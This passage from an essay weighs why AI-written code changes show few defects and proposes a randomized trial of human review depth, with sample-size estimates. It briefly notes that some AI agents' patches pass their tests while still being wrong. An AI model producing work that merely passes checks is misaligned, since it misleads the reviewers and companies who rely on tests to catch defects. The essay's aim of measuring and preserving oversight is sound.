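| AI gets the safer tasks | AI-written changes rarely touch critical code | Randomly assign comparable tasks to people and AI |
| The defects have not surfaced yet | Problems per change keep growing as the changes age | Follow each month's changes for a year or more |

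These explanations have different consequences. If AI now writes better code, a company can safely review less of it. If AI was only given easy tasks, the same policy would fail as soon as agents started on harder work, such as the payment system. If the defects haven't surfaced yet, they will take longer to remove as more code comes to depend on them.

The first two explanations are probably incomplete, because some of the agents' patches that pass their tests are still wrong and people often miss silent defects. But the tasks in the studies that found this were not a sample of the changes companies merge. The last explanation is hardest to rule out, because agents have only recently become widely used and most studies follow the code for less than a year.

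A randomized trial of review depth would separate the effect of review from the effects of AI authorship and task difficulty. A company could randomly select half of the changes that its rules allow to skip human review and give them a full review anyway. Both halves would contain the same mix of AI-written code and easy tasks, so any later difference in fixes, incidents or maintenance time would come from the review. The trial would not remove a safeguard from risky code, but its result would apply only to the kinds of change that qualify to skip review.

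The trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of fully reviewed changes later cause a known defect and 2.4% of the others do, which is about the increase that the company's fall in review coverage might produce. The trial would need about 21,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If skipping review doubled the rate to 4%, it would need about 1,100 per group. These figures assume that changes are independent, so a company where a few teams write most of the code would need more.

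The company that doubled its output produced almost 200,000 pull requests in 28 months, so a large firm could run a trial of this size. The inspection experiment from before AI and Meta's trials of AI-written fixes also used random assignment on real work.

Such a trial would produce useful results well before the long follow-up ended. Every serious defect the extra reviewers found would be one the company had been about to merge without a human reader, so the count would give a minimum estimate of how many such defects it was already merging. The later months would show how many of those defects matter in practice, since some faulty code never runs and some gets replaced before it does any harm.
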